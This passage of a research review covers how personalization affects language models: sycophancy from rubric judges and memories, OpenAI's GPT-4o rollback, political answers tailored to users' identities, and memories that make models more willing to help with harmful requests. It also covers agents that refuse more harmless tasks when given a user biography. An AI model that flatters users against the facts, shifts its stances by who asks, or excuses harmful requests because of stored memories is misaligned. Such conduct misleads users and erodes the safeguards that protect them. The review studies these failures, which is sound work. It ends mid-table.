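Rewards can also come from a language-model judge that follows written criteria, called a rubric. The second Meta study tested whether well-meant criteria can make a policy sycophantic. From a list of 3,602 values, the researchers selected 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

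For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small policy, Llama 3.2 3B, with a rubric emphasizing the value and another with a rubric emphasizing its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts and the second on 36.9%. A policy trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

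This evidence concerns a reward shared by all users. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the experiment shows that such rubrics can cause sycophancy but not how often they do. A personalized judge might have the same problem with individual users. For example, P-GenRM turns a persona into weighted scoring criteria, and for a user who values support, those criteria could resemble the ones in this study.

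### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

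The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using user feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

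Tests before release had missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions.

The ratings contributed to a reward that applied to all users, so this kind of failure can occur without personalized rewards. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. The company published no measurements separating the effects of the ratings, memory and the other changes.

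OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalization, saying that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. The features it described, such as a choice of default personalities, let users state what they want. Stated preferences carry a different risk from a reward inferred from ratings, because users can ask for a friendly tone without also asking the model to hide their mistakes from them.

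### Profiles and memories in the context

The third Meta study tested context personalization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement, each tailored to one of 953 invented users, and gave them to 14 models. Before a message, a model might see a one-paragraph profile of the user, a long conversation of about 32,000 tokens, both, or nothing. No reward changed. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with seeing nothing:

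| What the model saw before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long text of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long text of maths, science and coding questions only | −1.45 |

Giving the model another user's profile made little difference, so the matching profile's effect can't come just from having a profile in the prompt. The information had to be relevant to the question. But conversations with a different user did slightly increase inappropriate agreement, which suggests that personal chat itself has some effect.

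The matching profile made all 14 models worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini), so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. All 14 are also at least a generation old. The invented users had clearer preferences than most real people, and the researchers wrote the messages to fit them, so the figures probably overstate the effect in everyday use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for correction.

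Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their ordinary questions to a chatbot, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model gave advice without any context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations:

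| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

As in the Meta study, a short profile usually did more harm than a long conversation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Impersonal filler text also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the increase from past conversations may be due to prompt length. In the Meta study, however, filler slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can take in a user's history without becoming more agreeable,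 at least on these ten conflicts.

Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, their term for an answer that reflects the user's viewpoint too closely. Two of the models explained a policy on topics such as abortion and taxes, and the students rated how well the explanations matched their own politics. Including past conversations didn't improve the match on average. It helped only when the model could infer a student's politics, and very accurate inferences raised the rating by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Whether a closer match is a fault depends on what the student wanted. A model with perfect steerable pluralism would score high on this measure whenever it was asked for the student's own view, but these students had only asked for an explanation of one possible policy.

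Commercial memory systems choose which facts about a user to put in the prompt, and those facts can also make a model more sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested four ways of storing and retrieving memories, using questions that contained factual errors related to the user's profile. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Scores dropped by similar amounts on moral dilemmas in which the user had taken a side. The models also gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each question token, which may help explain why the memories influenced them too much.

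### More independent as advisers, less so in debates

Personalization doesn't always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates how a model talks to a user from whether it accepts the user's beliefs. The study gave nine models the same prompts with and without a randomly chosen, invented persona that described the user's personality, education and circumstances. A language model then compared each pair of answers. If the persona had no effect, the personalized answer would rank higher on any given quality 50% of the time.

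| Task | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% (how the user framed the problem) |
| Judging who was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% (how the user framed the problem) |
| Debate | Not tested | Not tested | 70% (openness to the user's opinion) |

When giving advice, the models were gentler with users they had information about, but more often challenged how those users saw their problems. Kelley and Riedl think a persona gives a model material for a diagnosis. For example, the model might suggest that an anxious person's real problem is fear of conflict, not the colleague they are complaining about. In debates, where the model acts more like a social peer, information about the user made it more open to the user's opinion.

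These percentages don't measure how large the differences were, since a slight difference in wording is enough to win a comparison. The role-based explanation is also uncertain, because the advice and debate tasks differed in much more than the model's role, and nobody told the models which role to play.

In a longer experiment, two copies of one model debated for ten rounds. Telling the defending copy its opponent's persona did not significantly change how often it abandoned its position. It abandoned its position more often only when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. A moving story may be more persuasive, so this finding is weaker evidence about stored profiles than about the arguments people make.

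Kelley and Riedl found that models given random personas blamed users about as often as without them. This seems to conflict with the results of Jain and colleagues, who used disputes from the same Reddit forum and found that memory profiles made most models much readier to excuse the user. One likely reason is that the memory profiles came with an instruction to use them, while the personas did not. Unlike the profiles in *OP-Bench*, random personas also didn't increase sycophancy on factual exam questions, to which they were irrelevant. All of these results are evidence about the effects of context, not of personalized rewards.

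### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy is more than a minor nuisance because people often don't recognise it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effects on 2,405 Americans in three experiments. They first showed that sycophancy was common. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

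In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half to one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly one and a half to three times as large among people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

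In one experiment that also varied the tone of the replies, a warm, informal reply influenced people's judgements no more than a neutral, machine-like one with the same verdict. So making a sycophantic assistant sound colder is unlikely to help, and a warm assistant can tell people they were wrong. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

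The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval but had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement alone. They also measured intentions immediately after a single conversation. The chatbots used neither personalized rewards nor stored profiles, so the harm comes from the agreement itself, regardless of why a chatbot agrees.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described the source as objective or fair. If they chose between answers to train their own reward models, the models would learn these preferences. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model would be correct to predict that they would choose the sycophantic answer.

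## Narrower answers, diverging models and echo chambers

In an echo chamber, people mostly hear their own opinions repeated. Critics of personalized AI use the term for three claims: that a user sees fewer options, that different groups get different pictures of the world, and that people's views harden as a result. Any one of these can be true without the others. An assistant that gives everybody the same short list narrows what each person sees without dividing anyone. An assistant could explain a tax policy at length to supporters of both parties while choosing different facts for each. And someone can read one-sided answers for months without changing their mind.

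The evidence also comes from different kinds of systems. Studies of missing options test personalization through context, the main experiment on diverging groups tests training on feedback, and most experiments on hardening views use chatbots instructed to agree with users.

### Useful options that go missing

Leaving out options can help the user, as when a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas and the model omits steak. Preference narrowing occurs only when the missing options would have been useful to that user, so measuring it requires a list of what the model could have suggested and a judgement about which of those suggestions would have helped.

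In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such lists for a test called PRISK. They combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 user profiles and collected the models' answers. For each request, they merged the suggestions made to all users into one list, typically of about 20 options. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user. Human annotators agreed with about 84% of a sample of these judgements.

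The coverage rate is the share of all the listed options that an answer includes, and useful-item recall is the share of the useful options it includes. In one example, the list had 39 options, 16 of them useful to a particular user. Given that user's profile, the model suggested 12 options, 7 of them useful, so its coverage rate was 12/39 (31%) and its useful-item recall was 7/16 (44%). Without the profile, it suggested 19 options.

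Thirteen models answered under four conditions. These are the averages:

| What the model had | Useful options included | Annotators' rating of usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 81.3% | 4.6 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Retrieved memories | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| Profile and memories | 39.6% | 4.3 |

The paper summarizes this result as an average "degradation" of 41.7%, which is the drop in percentage points from the first row (81.3) to the last (39.6). Relative to the starting level, the models lost about half of the useful options. The paper's other headline figures, 45.9% for irrelevant personal remarks and 61.7% for sycophancy, are also drops in points on scales from 0 to 100, not the share of answers that went wrong.

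Recall fell for all 13 models. With both a profile and memories, it dropped from 71% to 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 79% to 51% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4-mini's recall barely fell with only memories, but dropped from 87% to 47% with only a profile.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A regression on 800 responses in the same paper estimates the effect of a profile at about 5.5 points and that of memories at 2.5, far less than the table suggests. In a separate check with a profile and three memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 included 62.5% of the useful options, compared with 30.6% for the same condition in the main results.

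The usefulness ratings hardly changed, perhaps because people judge only the options they see. If so, a developer can't detect the problem from users' ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings won't learn to restore the missing options.

Some of the omissions followed stereotypes. When users asked about ways to earn extra income, the models steered those aged 22 or under toward online surveys and small digital tasks, and women toward selling crafts and freelance photography. They were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health. This analysis covered one request and tested 42 options separately for each user attribute, so chance could produce a couple of significant differences per attribute. Still, the pattern resembles how demographic labels distorted language-model judges' ratings.

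Wang and colleagues also told five models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. This stopped most of the irrelevant personal remarks, but recall rose by only 5 to 14 points. GPT-5.4-mini's recall went from 39% to 45%, far below the 87% it reached with no information about the user. Evidently, a profile can affect what a model leaves out even when the model doesn't mention it.

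No reward changed in any of these tests, so they can't show whether a personalized reward model would narrow answers too.

### One assistant, different answers

Assistants already answer some political questions differently depending on who is asking. Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed AI systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. They revealed it through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

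On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took whatever position matched the user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok also adapted its answers on gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned, so a person's view on one issue can affect the answers they get on another.

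On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user. All six agreed with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on political topics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt.

Survey questions show a similar effect. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models initially answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be progressive, the answers changed little, presumably because they were already close to what a progressive would say.

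Stored information can have the same effect as a stated identity. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) gave ChatGPT a user's opinions on four issues, through its memory or custom instructions, then asked about other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican-leaning persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic-leaning one. The study used only three personas and eight questions, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it. Like the two larger studies, it tests context personalization.

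### Models that drift apart

Groups can also come to see the world differently because they use different models. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a process that could reinforce itself. People choose a model that suits their politics, the developer trains that model on feedback from its users, and the model moves closer to those users' views, which attracts more people like them.

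Some evidence supports the first step. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. And 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues started with two identical copies of a model and 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. The model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and 50 simulated users each supplied at most one preference pair per question. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. They trained each copy on its own users' preferences with DPO, then asked both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps.

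The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the new questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs each. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies still diverged on 34–40% of questions in policy areas left out of training, but the other two models' political leanings carried over to those areas less consistently.

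These percentages don't predict how far commercial models will diverge, because the feedback was synthetic and deliberately extreme. Each audience was split 90/10 between the parties, and every simulated user preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported a policy, 58% of real people in the mostly Democratic audience and 42% in the mostly Republican one would favour it. Among the simulated users, the figures would be 90% and 10%. The divergence also depended on the strength of the training. With half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, the copies diverged on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

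Some of the divergence may also be random, since even two copies trained on the same kind of feedback can differ. The main experiment had no such pair, so the consistent political direction is better evidence than the size of the divergence. The experiment shows how a policy can absorb one group's preferences, but it doesn't test a separate reward model or a reward fitted to an individual.

### Pooling the feedback

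A developer can weaken this process by training every model on feedback from all users. Törnberg and colleagues tested this remedy on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
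| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the two copies received separate random samples from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% roughly indicates how much they differ by chance. Each figure comes from a single run, but the steady decline suggests that pooling reduces divergence. In a related test without pooling, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased divergence from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the users' opinions were no more extreme. Collecting more feedback from the same audiences could therefore be enough to make models diverge.

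Fully pooling feedback, as a global reward model does, can leave minorities badly served. It also may not prevent a model from giving different groups different answers if the training data identifies whose preferences are whose. In another experiment, the researchers trained a single copy of each model on a balanced mix of preferences, with every example labelled as coming from a Democrat or a Republican. They then asked new questions with each label. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of the questions, while Qwen did so for 3–4%. GPT-OSS's results were less consistent and depended on the wording of the prompt.

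This experiment combines context personalization with a personalized training signal, since the prompt named the user's party and the preferred answer depended on it. A model trained this way might give people less reason to switch to a competitor whose politics they prefer. It could also divide people further if they first choose a model whose politics they like and then get answers tailored to their party. The experiment used only one training run per model, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

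To see what might happen over many rounds of choice and training, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models. Every user and model has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and users tend to choose models close to their own position. After each round, a model moves as follows:

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

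η is how strongly the model responds to its users, and λ is how strongly training pulls it back to the centre. If its users' average position stays at −0.32, the model eventually settles at −0.32 × η / (η + λ). With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, that is −0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 changes it to −0.16.

In the full simulation, the audiences changed along with the models. Four models that started close together moved apart, and those that began slightly to the left or right generally kept their order. Pooling the feedback or randomly reassigning it largely prevented the models from moving apart.

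The simulation shows only that the process is possible. Its simulated users care about a model's politics but not its quality or price. The main setting for how much politics matters to them is near the top of the range suggested by the human experiment, and other plausible settings produce no growing divide. The researchers also did not test whether real people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose between them on that basis.

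### Do people's views harden?

Evidence on this question is thin and conflicting. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* provides the clearest evidence that chatbots can harden people's views, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations about politics with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots influenced attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them because they were validating. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make the chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarizing.

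People also preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants likewise preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and trusted them more.

An ordinary chatbot may affect people differently from one designed to agree with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without a chatbot.

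The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker moderating effect but did not significantly polarize people. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

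This is probably because even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This is reassuring about one-off decisions, but people may be less willing to reconsider their politics than their investments. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that in the earlier political experiments, standard models had no effect on attitudes, and only chatbots made explicitly agreeable or disagreeable sometimes shifted them.

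People can learn from a chatbot whose sources don't match their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, had 705 Americans check news headlines with chatbots that used either left-leaning or right-leaning sources. Both kinds raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among users with opposing politics. The chatbots also changed people's trust when their verdicts were wrong or inconclusive.

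Unlike these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) isolates the effect of tailoring an answer to a particular person. It randomly varied whether a chatbot used a participant's personal data while trying to change their mind. According to a summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), personalization had a small effect compared with factors such as model size and rhetorical strategy, whether it came from prompts, fine-tuning or personalized reward models. There is little other evidence on how personalized rewards affect people's attitudes, but these chatbots were trying to persuade people, whereas an echo chamber confirms what they already think.

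In a longer experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots had a profile or memories of earlier conversations, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalization. The study tested context personalization and did not examine political views.

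Tailoring can even help correct beliefs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), the chatbot had the correct answer on whether a statement was true. It kept the facts the same for everyone and adapted only its argument, using each person's preferred news sources and style of rhetoric.

To find out whether personalized rewards harden people's views, researchers would need to follow users for months. One group would use an assistant steered by a reward fitted to each user's own choices, a second would use one steered by a global reward, and a third would have no assistant. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether personalization had hardened people's views or the global assistant had softened them.

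### The loop between a model and its users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a belief could gradually harden if people and models keep learning from each other, because users mistake their own opinions for independent evidence. Suppose many people tell a chatbot that a local river is unsafe, and its developer trains the next version on those conversations. The new version repeats the claim when users ask about the river, and they become more confident because a second source seems to agree.

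In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from an AI that combines everyone's estimates. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means treating it as equal to one's own. False beliefs become permanent if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, everybody eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the same evidence counts again in every round and confidence grows faster than new observations can correct it, so nobody reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

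Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that lock-in is harder in the small ones if the weights stay the same. With one user and a private model, lock-in requires λ₁ × λ₂, the product of the weights they give each other's beliefs, to exceed 1. A user who gives the model's belief half the weight of their own would lock in a false belief only if the model gave the user's belief more than double weight. But the weights probably wouldn't stay the same, because a personalized model learns much more from its one user than a global model learns from any individual.

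The team also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. Real people have other sources of information and may defer less.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations. Over a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the team followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures declined significantly, and something other than the updates may have caused those declines. The study did not examine personalized rewards, so any loss of variety would have come from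 models that many people shared.

### A shared model also narrows what people see

A global reward model can limit variety by favouring the same answers for everyone. Suppose a request has 20 useful options. A global model shows every user the same eight, while a personalized model shows each user five chosen for them. With personalization, each user sees fewer options, but the population as a whole could see all 20 instead of eight. If people talk to one another, personalization may spread more ideas.

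In PRISK's data, for example, the personalized answers to the request with 39 options together contained far more suggestions than the 12 to 19 in the non-personalized answers shown for comparison. Measuring only what each user misses therefore overlooks a possible benefit of personalization, while measuring only variety across the population overlooks the harm to a user who misses a useful option.

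A shared answer can also have a political slant. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did, on average, for every model tested except Grok, though the direction varied by issue. Pooling feedback from all users stops models from drifting apart, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each user's feedback.

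A global reward model also doesn't have to give everyone a single view. It could favour answers that set out several reasonable positions, as Overton pluralism recommends. Everyone would then see the same broad range of views, provided that the people whose choices train the reward model prefer balanced answers to ones that agree with them.

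## What personalization does to safety rules

An assistant that knows a user's tastes still has to refuse some of that user's requests. A rule against helping with fraud, for example, is a shared constraint, which applies to all users whatever their preferences. A personalized reward can weaken such a rule by scoring an answer that breaks it higher than a refusal. Context personalization can also weaken it if memories stored about the user keep the policy from detecting that the rule applies.

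### Safety as one term in a sum

A simple personalized reward might add up just two features:

reward = safety + w × personal fit

where w is the weight that this user's reward gives to personal fit. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2 lower than a refusal on safety and 1.5 higher on personal fit. If w is 1, the harmful answer's total is 0.5 lower and it loses. If w is 2, its total is 1 higher and it wins. The order changes at a weight of 1.33.

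With best-of-N sampling, the harmful answer beats the refusal with any lead, provided the policy generates it as a candidate. With reinforcement learning, the size of the lead also matters. If the original policy gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and a refusal otherwise, a lead of 1 raises the rate of harmful answers to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5. If w were 1, the same training at β = 5 would lower the rate to less than 0.1%.

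A user who wants nothing harmful but usually picks direct answers over hedged ones may still get a personalized reward that scores every refusal poorly. How much a user's preferences weigh against safety also depends on how consistently the user chooses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a user who picks the better-fitting answer 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.9, while one who picks it 75% of the time has a gap of 1.1. The more consistent user's preferences could therefore outweigh a safety score that the other user's would not.

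Doubling the weight on safety would raise the threshold for w from 1.33 to 2.67, which some users might still exceed. Replacing the sum with a constraint would avoid the problem. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that adding a learned safety reward to another reward requires careful tuning, especially when their numerical scales differ. A safety reward learned from pooled choices can also pick up preferences unrelated to safety. In one test, most users shared a goal and contributed ten times more data than the rest. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour over unsafe behaviour, but it also over-rewarded whatever suited the majority. The paper studies reinforcement learning in general, not chatbots, but the arithmetic of adding rewards is the same in both.

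Some personalized reward models have no separate safety term. Cai and colleagues add up two base rewards, both learned from people's choices, and acknowledge that their method does not explicitly enforce shared safety constraints.

### A direct test on reward models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how personalization affects a reward model's safety scores. They started with a model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs in which one answer is generally agreed to be better. Accuracy on the safety and reasoning pairs fell by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

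The loss of accuracy on safety and reasoning depended on whose choices the copies learned. It was substantial for two sets of simulated users, who disagreed on 87% of pairs in one set and 100% in the other. Accuracy stayed about the same for five real annotators of Reddit summaries, who disagreed on 49%. This is only mildly reassuring, because people's choices between summaries are weak evidence of how they would judge an answer to a dangerous request.

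The experiment also can't show how much of the loss came from personalization itself. It compared the fine-tuned models with the model before fine-tuning, and further training on any data that don't teach safety can undo some of what a model learned earlier. A global reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs might have lost as much. And the result may not apply to methods that fit only user weights, because fine-tuning a whole copy of the model changes far more.

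There is little other direct evidence, because tests of personalized reward models usually leave out safety. Nobody has established how often an assistant steered by a personalized reward would break a safety rule that it would keep under a global reward.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Researchers have measured much more about context personalization. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) describes a failure called intent legitimation, in which harmless memories of a user lead a model to interpret a harmful request as innocent. The memories are true, and nobody has tampered with them. In one example, an agent with memories of a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request involving fire as a question about campfires.

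PS-Bench, a benchmark from January 2026, tests a model on the same 750 harmful requests with and without memories. The requests, most of which come from existing safety tests, cover eight categories, including self-harm, hate speech and financial crime. The memories come from long everyday conversations of ten invented users. Five memory systems stored the conversations, and each added three memories to the prompt for every request. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if it went along with the request and gave details that could help someone do harm. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

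| Model | Harmful responses without memory | With memory (range over five systems) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 138–244% |

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which depend heavily on the starting point. DeepSeek's increase of 244% is a rise of 22 percentage points from a low base. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest increase, but it gave the most harmful responses without memory and about as many as GPT-4o with memory. Every model still responded safely to most requests. The requests range from insults to help with serious crimes, and the averages don't separate them by severity.

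Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, illness or loneliness, to some users' histories. Harmful responses increased mainly when the theme was relevant to the request, as money trouble is to a request about financial crime. For unrelated requests, the rate stayed about the same or fell. The extra text alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase, though each theme was tested on only two users.

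The team also rewrote harmful requests to fit each user's life, producing 1,986 new ones. Without memories, Qwen3-235B gave harmful responses to these about as often as to the original requests, but with memories it gave them much more often. The increase was largest for a user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for one who mostly chatted about daily routines.

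The team looked for a mechanism by comparing Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests with and without memories. Adding memories moved these representations closer to those of harmless requests. This is consistent with the model misjudging the user's intent, but adding any harmless text might have a similar effect.

Their remedy has two steps. The agent looks for retrieved memories that could make the request seem legitimate, then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften an unsafe request. The memories themselves stay in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful responses 23.1% of the time without memory:

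| Memory system | Harmful responses | With the remedy | Score on questions about past conversations | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

Guo and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that intent legitimation causes much of the damage. But with two of the systems, the rate fell below its level without any memory, so the reminder must also have made the model more cautious in general. The usefulness test consisted of questions about past conversations, so it didn't measure whether the agent had started refusing harmless requests.

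### A biography that made agents more cautious

Yildirim (March 2026) found nearly the opposite in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*. The study used 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a test in which agents use tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, along with harmless versions of the tasks. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and occasional travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the same biography.

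The plain biography generally lowered the harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. The score fell from 51.8% to 46.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 38.9% to 32.1% for DeepSeek 3.2 and from 13.7% to 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals rose, but on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. The table shows refusal rates for two models:

| Model and type of task | No biography | Biography | Biography with mental health condition |
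|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
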